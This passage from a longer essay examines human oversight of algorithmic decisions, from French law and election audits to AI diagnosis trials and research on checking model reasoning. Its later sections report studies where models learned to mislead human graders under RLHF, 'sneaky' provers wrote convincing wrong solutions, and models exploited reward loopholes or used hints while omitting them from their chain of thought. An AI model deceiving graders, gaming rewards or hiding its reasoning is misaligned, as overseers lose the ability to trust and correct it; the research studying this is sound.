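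Validation is harder to define when the algorithm is a large learned model. A revision might change millions of numerical weights that mean nothing to the official who must approve it. She could test the new version on several thousand old cases and approve it if it made fewer mistakes. This might be enough, since the Council did not define validation. But the test would not obviously enable her to explain in detail why the woman was refused, as she must whenever an algorithm decides alone. A model that never changes after training avoids the ban on self-revision, but the official might still be unable to explain its decisions. For systems that exceed human expertise, the duty to explain is probably the greater obstacle.

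### How France has applied the rule

French administrations found even the ordinary duties of transparency difficult. ENA's *Ethique et responsabilité des algorithmes publics* (2020), a report from the country's former school for senior civil servants, describes compliance as uneven and gradual. Administrations saw the work as a constraint too large for their resources, had trouble interpreting the law and wanted more help. The Council has not abandoned the 2018 decision. Its documentary file for a later case lists the decision among the precedents on algorithms (Conseil constitutionnel, 2023).

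The main recent dispute is about a system that the rule may not cover. The CNAF, the national family benefits fund, gives each beneficiary a risk score and uses the scores to choose whom to investigate. Fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn the fund's refusal to withdraw the system. Amnesty International (2024) published their complaint in English. Ten more organisations joined in January 2026 (La Quadrature du Net, *CNAF’s discriminatory scoring algorithm*, 2026). The coalition relies on data protection law and the ban on discrimination, and wants the French court to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

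The 2018 decision would be harder to use against the CNAF, because it covers only decisions made by an algorithm alone. A high score leads to an investigation, and the fund can say that a member of staff decides the family's benefits. The claimants could reply that being singled out for investigation is a significant decision, much as the EU court held that a credit score can be one. But a strict rule for fully automated decisions puts few limits on systems that only direct an official's attention.

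On 15 January 2026 the fund published the source code of its current algorithm, which it had previously refused to disclose. Five days later it filed a brief that still defended keeping the code secret, as the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and the other claimants pointed out to the court. La Quadrature du Net welcomed the publication but thought it insufficient. The group had obtained an internal CNAF study from 2025 and says the study acknowledged that the algorithm has discriminatory effects.

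### Making software errors detectable

While lawyers argued about whether voters could trust voting computers, researchers worked on elections that would not need such trust. *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) proposed that officials prefer systems in which an undetected change or error in the software cannot cause an undetectable change or error in the outcome. Rivest (2008) later published the idea in a journal under the same title. The Nedap machines fail this test because software that switched votes would leave no trace. A machine that also prints each vote for the voter to check can pass it.

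Rivest and Wack's definition does not mention citizens. A cryptographic system whose errors only a mathematician could detect would satisfy it, but might well fail the German test. The definition also requires only that errors be detectable, not that anyone check for them. Paper ballots make a false result detectable even if they stay locked in a cupboard and nobody examines them.

A random sample of the paper ballots is often enough to check the result without counting them all by hand. Election researchers call this procedure a risk-limiting audit. In one common form, auditors need only the reported result and the paper ballots. Suppose the machines report that one candidate beat another by 55% to 45%. The auditors start with the number 1 and draw ballots at random. They multiply the number by 1.1 for each ballot marked for the reported winner and by 0.9 for each ballot marked for the loser.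 If the number reaches 20, they stop and confirm the result. Otherwise they keep going, if necessary until they have counted every ballot by hand.

The threshold is 20 because, if the reported winner actually lost, the auditors will then confirm the result at most 5% of the time. This figure is called the risk limit. To see where it comes from, suppose the race was really a tie. Each ballot is then equally likely to multiply the number by 1.1 or by 0.9, so on average the number stays the same. The auditors are like a gambler who enters a fair game with €1. Her chance of ever holding €20 is at most one in 20, or 5%, however long she plays. If the reported winner lost, the game is worse than fair and the chance is smaller still.

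If the machines were right, the number tends to grow. With a margin *m*, written as a fraction, its natural logarithm rises by about *m*²/2 per ballot on average. It has to reach ln(1/*α*), where *α* is the risk limit. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives

number of ballots ≈ 2 ln(1/*α*) / *m*².

For a 10-point margin and a 5% risk limit, this is 2 × 3.0 / 0.01, or about 600 ballots. A sample of 600 that matched the reported result exactly would contain 330 ballots for the winner and 270 for the loser. This would bring the auditors' number to just over 20.

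The formula does not include the size of the electorate, so 600 ballots are about as informative in a country of 50 million voters as in a large city. But the sample must grow sharply as the margin shrinks. Auditors need about 15,000 ballots at a margin of 2 percentage points and about 60,000 at 1 point. In a very close race, the sample would be so large that counting every ballot may be just as practical.

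The formula assumes two candidates, no invalid ballots, and a true margin equal to the reported one. It gives an approximate average, and an audit can by chance take much longer. The 5% guarantee holds even if the reported margin is wrong, but it requires that every ballot have the same chance of selection and that the paper ballots be complete and unaltered. If someone has replaced ballots, the audit will check the result against the replacements.

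A risk-limiting audit thus caps the false acceptance rate before anyone knows which results are wrong. The auditors don't need to know how the software works, how often it fails or whether somebody has tampered with it, and the cap stays the same even if the software becomes far more complex.

### When there is no paper to count

All this depends on an independent record of the right answer that people can read. Elections have an unusually good one, because the marks on valid ballots determine who won and are not just evidence of it.

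Even a paper record is independent of the voting machine that printed it only if voters check it. In the German case, the interior ministry objected that a paper record could not restore trust in a machine if the machine had printed it. Voters can look at the paper before casting it, but this safeguard depends on how carefully they look. Suppose a machine misprints 100 of 10,000 votes, and one voter in ten reads the printout carefully. About ten of the affected voters will notice, and officials then have to decide whether the machine is faulty or those voters pressed the wrong key. Ballots that voters mark by hand avoid this problem.

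Some administrative decisions allow something similar. The French benefits fund could investigate a random sample of families and record how many it had overpaid. Investigators can establish an overpayment from payslips and the benefit rules without understanding the algorithm. The fund could then compare the findings with the algorithm's scores to see whether it sends investigators to some groups more often than those groups' errors warrant. This would cost money and put innocent families through an investigation, but it would produce a record independent of the algorithm.

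A lender has more difficulty checking its refusals, because a single refusal has no equivalent of the ballot to check it against. The lender could lend to a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise refuse and wait several years. That would show how often the model is wrong about such people, but not whether it was wrong about a particular applicant who was refused.

### What the courts were willing to give up

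Critics of strict rules like these usually complain that they deprive people of better systems. Supporters of voting machines claimed that the machines made accidental invalid votes and counting errors virtually impossible, saved money, and made volunteers easier to recruit because counting took less time.

The Constitutional Court accepted that fewer errors would serve the equality of votes, but did not think this justified giving up all verification. A machine with a paper record can reduce errors too. As for speed, the constitution does not require a result on election night, and German officials could usually announce a provisional one within hours without machines. The Court does allow exceptions when the gain is important enough. For example, it permits postal voting, which weakens public monitoring, because it enables more people to vote.

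Requiring understandability sacrificed little in this case, largely because people can count ballots well. A computer may be faster and make fewer mistakes, but the task is within human understanding. The judgment is therefore of limited help in deciding what a court should do when the only available check would remove most of a system's advantage.

The French rule could do much more harm. *Le coup de data permanent*, an article in a French law review, explains that learning algorithms can improve with use, without human intervention. Suppose the housing office's algorithm could halve its wrong decisions from 40 to 20 per thousand by revising itself, but staff need six months to review the change before using it. If the office decides 10,000 cases in that time, the delay leads to 200 more wrong decisions, some of which wrongly leave families without help.

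The Council treated the question as one about the limits of public power and did not weigh losses of this kind. In its view, an authority may decide by algorithm only under rules that it has fixed beforehand and can explain to the person concerned. There is a good argument for this even if the algorithm is more accurate. Someone refused under a known rule can show that the authority misapplied the rule or that the rule is unlawful. If nobody knows the rule, she can only say that the decision seems wrong, and the authority can reply that its algorithm is usually right.

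The objection is strongest when refusing to use the better system harms the people the rule is supposed to protect. A family that would have received help under the revised algorithm gains little from a clear explanation of why the old one turned it down. The French rule reduces this harm by letting an official use the self-revising algorithm as advice, as long as it is not the sole basis of her decision. The office can then keep much of the improvement, but the protection depends on whether she would notice and reject a wrong recommendation.

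## Medical diagnoses that doctors could not have reached themselves

The French rule depends on an official who can notice when an algorithm's advice is wrong. Hospitals that use AI to suggest diagnoses depend on doctors in the same way, but some AI systems are now right much more often than the doctors who would have to check them. In October 2026, *Science* published a Microsoft study that measured this difference for a system called MAI-DxO.

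### Microsoft's comparison with doctors

The study relies mainly on puzzling cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An early version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), turns 304 of these cases into an interactive exam. A doctor or an AI system first reads two or three sentences about a patient, and can then ask questions and order tests until ready to commit to one diagnosis.

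A language model with access to the full case reveals only what the participant asks for. If someone orders a test that the journal did not report, the model invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was not useful. A second model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment.

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that make an existing language model act as a panel of five doctors. One ranks the three most likely diagnoses, another picks tests to distinguish between them, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. A fourth monitors the cost, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

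A Chinese article on the study, DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), retells one of its examples. A patient had suffered for months from falls, weak legs and easy bruising, along with bleeding gums and lost teeth. The language model GPT-5, working without the panel, focused on nerve problems, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with an earlier gastric bypass and a diet low in fruit. It raised the possibility of scurvy, which a vitamin C test confirmed.

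Microsoft announced its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). EconoTimes reports in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) that the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the journal's cases. Doctors who could use textbooks and online references found it in 36%, and doctors without them in 22%. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. The tests it chose also cost less than those the doctors chose, according to Lapid (2026) in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*.

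In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) criticised the early version because its 21 doctors could not consult textbooks or colleagues. This criticism applies only partly to the later figures, since references helped the doctors but left most of the gap. The doctors still worked alone, and Microsoft did not compare the system with teams of specialists. Nori and colleagues recruited only generalists for the early version, and they acknowledge that such doctors might normally refer a complex case to someone else. Every patient in the journal's cases was ill, so the researchers could not measure how often the system would find a disease in a healthy person.

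The results therefore don't establish that MAI-DxO beats the best human experts, because the correct diagnoses it was scored against came from doctors who had eventually worked out what was wrong with each patient. But a hospital that uses such a system will often ask a single generalist to approve its diagnoses, and the study suggests that she could not have reached many of them herself.

### What a doctor could mean by approving a diagnosis

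A careful doctor might work out her own diagnosis first and approve the system's only if the two match. The table gives a rough estimate, based on the study's figures, of what would happen in 1,000 cases of each kind. This assumes that the doctor and the system make their mistakes independently.

| Who is right | Very hard cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 299 | 376 |
| Only the system | 531 | 424 |
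| Only the doctor | 61 | 94 |
| Neither | 109 | 106 |

If the doctor and the system err independently, they will seldom name the same wrong disease, so a match would be excellent evidence that the diagnosis is right. Requiring a match would very rarely let a wrong diagnosis through, but on the hard cases it would also reject 531 of the system's 830 correct diagnoses. If the doctor then followed her own opinion whenever the two differed, she would be right 36% of the time, the same as without the system. Always deferring to the system would make her right 83% of the time, but her approval would then be worthless as a check.

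To improve on the system, she would have to recognise many of the 61 cases where only she is right and overrule it in few of the 531 where only it is right. Real mistakes are not independent, which could help or hurt her. The cases the system gets wrong may be even harder for her, but some of its mistakes may be ones that any doctor would spot.

The doctor can do better by checking the diagnosis with a different method from the one the system used to find it. In the scurvy case, the hard part was thinking of a disease that few doctors ever see. Once someone has suggested it, a blood test can confirm it or rule it out. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), a report on a different study, describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who gets worse during treatment. The doctors suspect that the medication isn't working. An AI model finds a history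 of lupus in the patient's records and correctly suggests that the disease could explain the decline. A doctor who had overlooked the lupus could find it in the same records within a minute and decide which tests to order next.

Some diagnoses cannot be confirmed by a test. Doctors diagnose migraine, for example, mostly from what the patient tells them and by ruling out other causes. Medical journals prefer to publish cases where the correct diagnosis is known, so published cases probably make diagnoses look easier to confirm than they usually are.

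When no test can confirm or rule out a diagnosis, the doctor has to consider what else could explain the symptoms. General-purpose language models may not help her much with this. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study in which 21 models, tested on 29 standard cases, got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but were poor at listing the possible alternatives. MAI-DxO's panel is supposed to keep track of alternatives, but a doctor may not notice when the correct one is missing from its list.

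A doctor who cannot judge the diagnosis itself can still contribute a good deal. She might know that the patient takes a drug missing from the records, or that he is too frail for the biopsy the system recommends. Nori and colleagues note that a practical system would have to consider factors such as discomfort, risk and waiting times, which their exam leaves out. The doctor could therefore honestly approve a decision because the facts are right, the next step is safe and the patient agrees to it. Her signature would mislead people only if they took it to mean that she had confirmed the diagnosis.

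### What the EU asks of a human overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Bauer (2026) summarises in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), and disregard or override the output or stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose competent, trained overseers and give them enough authority. AI in medical devices often counts as high-risk, but these duties will not apply to such products until August 2028.

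Article 14 does not require the overseer to be as good at the task as the system, or to confirm each result. A doctor can understand one of MAI-DxO's limits, for example, by knowing that its developers never tested it on healthy people. But overriding a diagnosis protects patients only if the diagnosis is wrong, and Article 14 does not explain how the doctor can tell.

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that the output doesn't show whether an overseer is able to catch mistakes. A regulator can see that a hospital appointed and trained her, but can't easily tell whether she would catch one. Her ability may also fade as the system improves. If she reviews 20 diagnoses a day, she encounters three or four mistakes daily when the system is wrong 17% of the time, but only one about every ten weeks when it is wrong 0.1% of the time, so she has little reason to expect one on any given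 day.

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and found two problems. First, people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and sometimes add biases of their own. Second, if lawmakers permit a doubtful system because a person will supervise it, and the person can't, the policy legitimises the system without making it safer. It also lets the agency and the vendor blame the person supervising it.

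Green wrote about governments, but a hospital could easily end up in the same position. Suppose it buys a diagnostic system, assigns a generalist to approve the results, and tells patients that a doctor makes every decision. If a wrong diagnosis harms a patient, the hospital can show that the generalist signed off on it. She had the authority to reject the diagnosis but no realistic way of knowing that she should.

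Green proposes a review before the algorithm is used, rather than better training for her. An agency would have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) agree that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, but they are more hopeful about fixing the problem. They propose dividing oversight among several people. In their example, an AI tool checks brain scans for bleeding. A radiologist reviews each result and can correct it. Developers monitor the tool's performance over many scans and retrain it if accuracy falls. A compliance officer uses patient reports to check that the hospital is meeting its obligations and can order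 changes.

This arrangement would catch some errors that no individual doctor could. If the tool began to miss bleeding in scans from a new machine, each radiologist might see only one odd result a month, but someone looking at all the scans would see a pattern. Gaube and colleagues also judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which is a much better standard than whether a supervisor is present.

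Gaube and colleagues have not shown that a radiologist looking at a single scan will recognise a mistake. They say that catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, and that effective oversight may sometimes be impossible. Both their proposal and Green's make human oversight depend on evidence that it works. The main difference is that Green would not let the agency adopt the system without that evidence, while Gaube and colleagues treat the missing evidence mainly as a problem for further research and design.

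### Whether explanations help doctors reject wrong advice

One obvious way to help the overseer is to show her why the system reached its conclusion. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without an explanation and by 4.4 points with one.

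The researchers also built models with deliberate faults. One rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The explanations were heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model, and for the faulty models they highlighted areas unrelated to the disease. A clinician who studied the map had a fair chance of noticing that something was wrong.

Faulty advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without an explanation and by 9.1 points when the heat map was shown as an explanation. The drop was about a fifth smaller with the heat map, but this difference could have been due to chance.

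Heat maps are a crude form of explanation because they show which parts of an image a model used but not what it inferred from them. Most of the clinicians didn't know that AI models could be biased in this way. Trained doctors who can read an argument in plain language might do better.

Qazi and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence of how faulty AI advice affects doctors' diagnoses in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received sound recommendations for every case, while the other half received recommendations with planted errors in three cases. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%. After statistical adjustment,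 the gap was 14 percentage points.

The training clearly didn't enable the doctors to ignore bad advice and do as well as their colleagues. It is harder to say how much the errors harmed them, because the second group also missed out on good advice in three cases. Without a group that worked unaided, nobody can separate that loss from the effect of being misled. A study of 40 clinicians who looked for torn knee ligaments in MRI scans tried to isolate automation bias. Bauer reports that this bias caused 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

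Other trials show that language models can improve doctors' performance on average. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors how they would manage a series of patients. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those with conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the doctors who had access to it.

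In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025), 70 clinicians and an AI system assessed cases independently, and the system then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but the trial was too small to show that it was better than clinicians working with it.

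This is good news for a patient whose doctor would otherwise have worked alone. It is less encouraging for oversight, because doctors working with the AI should have beaten the AI alone if they had often caught its mistakes and kept its correct answers. Both trials also used cases whose answers other doctors already knew. Readers could find it harder to spot errors in the explanations of a system that knows much more than they do, especially if it has learned in training to persuade whoever grades it.

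### Judging the system by its results

A hospital could instead judge a diagnostic AI by testing its outcomes, as people do with medicines, and stop asking doctors to understand each diagnosis. Alex London (2019) defends this approach in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, arguing that doctors had good reason to prescribe aspirin and lithium, as well as paracetamol, without knowing how they worked.

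London also thinks that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a rule that favours decisions people can explain may favour a convincing story over an accurate result. For example, in the 1980s doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because such beats often precede sudden death. The reasoning was easy to follow, and the drugs did suppress the beats. But when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on the placebo.

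A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows how AI can be tested by its outcomes. *Interval Cancer, Sensitivity, and Specificity Comparing AI-Supported Mammography Screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results. About 106,000 women were randomly assigned to one of two kinds of screening. In one group, two radiologists read each woman's scans, as is standard in Sweden. In the other, AI software first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans with the highest score, and one radiologist read the rest. In both groups, radiologists decided whom to call back for further tests.

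The researchers also had to find the cancers that screening had missed. They did this by counting interval cancers, which are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. The share of cancers that screening caught is

cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

Radiologists with AI support detected 338 of 420 cancers (80.5%), while those using standard reading detected 262 of 355 (73.8%). The share of cancers missed, which corresponds to the false acceptance rate of a "no cancer" result, was therefore about 20% with AI support and about 26% without it. False alarms were no more common with AI support, and in earlier results from the trial, it reduced the number of scans radiologists had to read by 44%.

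The trial showed this without anyone having to understand why the software gave one scan a 9 and another a 10. It measured what happened to women when radiologists and the software worked together, so the results include the effects of any automation bias among the radiologists, but they don't show how the software would perform alone.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the additional cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have harmed the woman. Earlier detection probably helped some of these women, but only a much longer study could show whether it saved lives.

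### What outcome testing needs

The fall in interval cancers was 12%, and it was small enough to be due to chance. This was not a failure of the trial, which the researchers had designed to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse. But it shows how many cases outcome testing can require when the important mistakes are rare. If *a* and *b* are the rates of interval cancer in the two groups, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs roughly

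7.8 × (*a* + *b*) / (*a* − *b*)²

women in each group. The rates were about 1.76 and 1.55 per 1,000, so the answer is around 590,000 women per group, or more than ten times as many as took part. Larger differences are far easier to detect. A method that halved the rate would need only about 27,000 women per group.

Trial results also have to arrive while they are still useful. Women joined the Swedish trial in 2021 and 2022, the researchers had to wait two years for interval cancers to appear, and they published the full results in January 2026. That delay is reasonable for screening software that changes slowly, but a hospital that tested a language model this way would get results for a model that its supplier had since replaced several times.

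Nori and colleagues argue that MAI-DxO reduces this problem because its panel can run on different models. It improved the accuracy of the models they tried by an average of 11 percentage points. A hospital can also repeat their exam whenever a new model appears and get the results quickly. But the exam measures agreement with a published diagnosis, not whether patients recover. Microsoft plans to study real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to EconoTimes, researchers there will compare the system's assessments with those of doctors who examine the patients independently.

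The Swedish figures also depend on conditions staying much the same. They may not hold in a country with different scanners, younger women or less experienced radiologists, or even in Sweden if radiologists gradually come to trust the software more and look less carefully. Hospitals can check for this by continuing to count interval cancers after the trial, which is similar to the monitoring that Gaube and colleagues recommend.

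### A decision without precedent

A system's track record is weak evidence of how well it handles a rare kind of case. If it has handled 300 similar patients without a mistake, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its error rate for such patients is below about 1%. After three patients without a mistake, the rate could still be above 60%. MAI-DxO's 83% is an average over 304 very different puzzles, and few of them will closely resemble the patient a doctor is treating.

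A more capable system might conclude that a patient has a disease nobody has described, and recommend removing his spleen. Doctors would have no earlier patients whose outcomes they could check. The system's score on published cases would not help much either, because the correct answers were all diagnoses that doctors already recognised. If the system had correctly identified an unknown disease in one of those cases, the grader would have marked it wrong.

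The doctor could ask the system what else should be true if its diagnosis is right. It might predict that the patient's blood contains an unusual protein, which a laboratory could look for, or that a drug will relieve his symptoms within a week. A successful prediction would be good evidence for the diagnosis, unless more ordinary explanations would lead to the same result. She could also try a treatment she can stop before considering one she can't undo.

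If the system can't offer such a prediction and the operation can't wait, the doctor has only the system's record on other kinds of patients and an argument she may not be able to judge. Refusing is also risky, because the patient may die without the operation. A trial could show whether patients do better when doctors follow such recommendations, but only after enough patients had faced the same decision.

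## Written reasoning offered as the justification

A doctor deciding whether to remove a spleen on a language model's advice can ask the model for its reasons. The model can write fluent reasons for almost any answer, including a wrong one. She can treat the text as a justification and check whether the reasons are true and support the operation, or she can treat it as a report of what produced the recommendation and look for signs that something irrelevant or improper influenced it.

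Like the dermatologist's defence of a diagnosis made at a glance, a text can be a good justification without being an accurate report.

### Models that learned to persuade their graders

Companies train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers adjust the first model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve wrong answers, this training can make the model better at winning approval without improving its answers.

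Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under ordinary training, using two small models of the time. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run it on their own tests.

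The researchers checked answers against those of readers without a time limit, and checked each program with an average of 34 tests. After RLHF, people approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but correctness barely improved. The table shows the false acceptance rate on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The reading task appears twice because the researchers ran it with two sources of ratings.

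| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general ratings of chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by *p*/*f*, and *p* can't be more than 1. So in the first row, even graders who approved every correct answer could have raised the odds by a factor of at most 2.4 before training and 1.5 after it. The actual graders did worse. Their overall error rate in this setting rose from 42.9% before training to 58.5% after it, which is higher than the 50% they could expect from tossing a coin to choose between the two answers.

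The programming graders hadn't stopped trying, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it. But its programs were more tangled and had fewer separate parts, so graders who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests. The researchers had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because people tend to check code with simple tests, and it became good at passing simple tests in general. One of its programs passed every test the grader wrote but only 27% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the official tests, though that model's programs often failed the grader's first test. On the reading task, the trained model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less.

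When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the answers improved and the wrong ones misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the original reward caused the problem. The percentages come from weak models and hurried readers, and people with an hour to spend would presumably have caught more of the errors, but a reviewer who has to approve dozens of decisions a day is also in a hurry.

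Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that examines a model's internal activity. It was nearly perfect at recognising flawed programs from a model that other researchers had trained to write them, but hardly better than chance on these models. Its performance on planted errors was therefore a poor guide to how well it would detect errors that arose without such training.

### Training a model to be checkable

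Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) set out to train the opposite habit in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using grade-school maths problems whose answers they knew. They first rewarded a model only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer and, late in training, became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people with 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from a less heavily trained model.

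The remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in training. Each round went as follows:

1. The verifier studied a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions and learned to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. The researchers told the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.
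3. The researchers added the new solutions to the material for training the next verifier, so that a trick which had worked once would stop working.

The reward that worked best compared each solution with others the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. Let *V* be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the group. Let *c* be 1 if the solution is correct and −1 if not, and let *h* be 1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky one. Then

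reward = *c* × *h* × *V* if *V* is above zero, and −1 otherwise.

A sneaky prover that writes a convincing wrong solution gets (−1) × (−1) × *V*, which is positive. A helpful prover that writes the same solution loses *V*. A prover loses a point for an unconvincing solution even when it is correct, so a helpful prover gains from a correct solution only if it convinces the verifier.

In an example from OpenAI's summary, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover multiplied five by nine and got 36. In the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three to get 15 for Shawna, then correctly multiplied that by five to get 75. Someone who checks only the arithmetic will miss the third-round error, because finding it requires comparing the solution with the question.

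People took no part in the training, but they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, these solutions were as readable as the original model's and were correct much more often. The sneaky prover's solutions became harder for people to judge, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

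Readability also limited accuracy. The helpful prover achieved only about half the accuracy gain from rewarding correct answers alone, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

The researchers also tried rewarding the prover only for the verifier's approval, which is close to ordinary RLHF. They let each round run until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were right. The verifier gradually became harder to fool, but they found no sign that people judged the solutions any more accurately.

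### A writer far stronger than its reader

For decisions beyond human expertise, it matters how much more capable the writer can be than the checker. Kirchner and colleagues got similar results with verifiers that had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and the prover ended up weak and its solutions hard to read. They could not rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause, but they suspect that a verifier can be too limited to check the work. A verifier as large as the prover also led to solutions that were hard to read, perhaps because the sneaky prover could then predict the verifier's mistakes.

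The human checkers were in a much easier position than the small verifier, because adults can solve grade-school maths problems on their own if they have a few minutes. The experiment therefore shows that training can help people who are competent but rushed, but not that it can make a text readable to someone who could never have solved the problem.

More recent work has done more to reduce the legibility tax than to widen the gap. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the tax in Kirchner's work at 20 points, with 60% accuracy against 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They divide the job between a solver, which finds the answer in whatever way works best, and a translator, which turns the result into a solution that a small verifier can check. On a set of 1,024 maths problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the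 translated solutions 56.9%. A single model trained in roughly the older way scored 22.3%, though Kim and Lee note that it could not work on the problem before writing its proof, which may explain part of the difference.

The experiment didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translator was also less than five times the size of the verifier, so the results provide little evidence about a far stronger translator. And the translator must keep the solver's answer, which was wrong 43% of the time. In those cases, its task is to make a wrong answer as convincing as it can, and the reader is protected only if the verifier rejects the result.

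### Whether the text reports what produced the answer

A translator's text can't be a first-hand report, because a different model found the answer. But many current models write at length before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. It looks like a record of the model working the problem out, and safety researchers would like to read it as one.

Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this reading in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model changed its answer from A to C, the hint had probably caused the change, and the researchers corrected for answers that change by chance. A faithful chain of thought should then mention that the model relied on the hint.

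"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" measured how often models' written reasoning mentioned a hint in the prompt when the models had used it to reach their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the hint looked like information obtained without permission, the figures were 41% and 19%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a reader could not take thoroughness as a sign of candour. Some of the reasoning that left it out gave an elaborate argument for a wrong answer the model had taken from the hint.

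The researchers also trained models in settings where a loophole let them earn full marks without solving the problem. The models learned to use the loophole in over 99% of cases, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

A model can follow simple hints like these without writing anything down, but a difficult problem may be different. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argued that today's models need written text as working memory for hard enough tasks. If so, a model planning an elaborate fraud would have to do some of the planning in text that people could read. The researchers also warned that this advantage might be fragile.

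*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, describes three ways to measure how much a reader can learn from a chain of thought, one of which is to change the input, as the hint test does. The results depend heavily on the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the models often left their cheating out of their written reasoning. In some runs, though, a model wrote about whether a step counted as cheating and then took it anyway, so anyone reading the reasoning as it was written could have intervened.

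### Reasoning that never reaches the page

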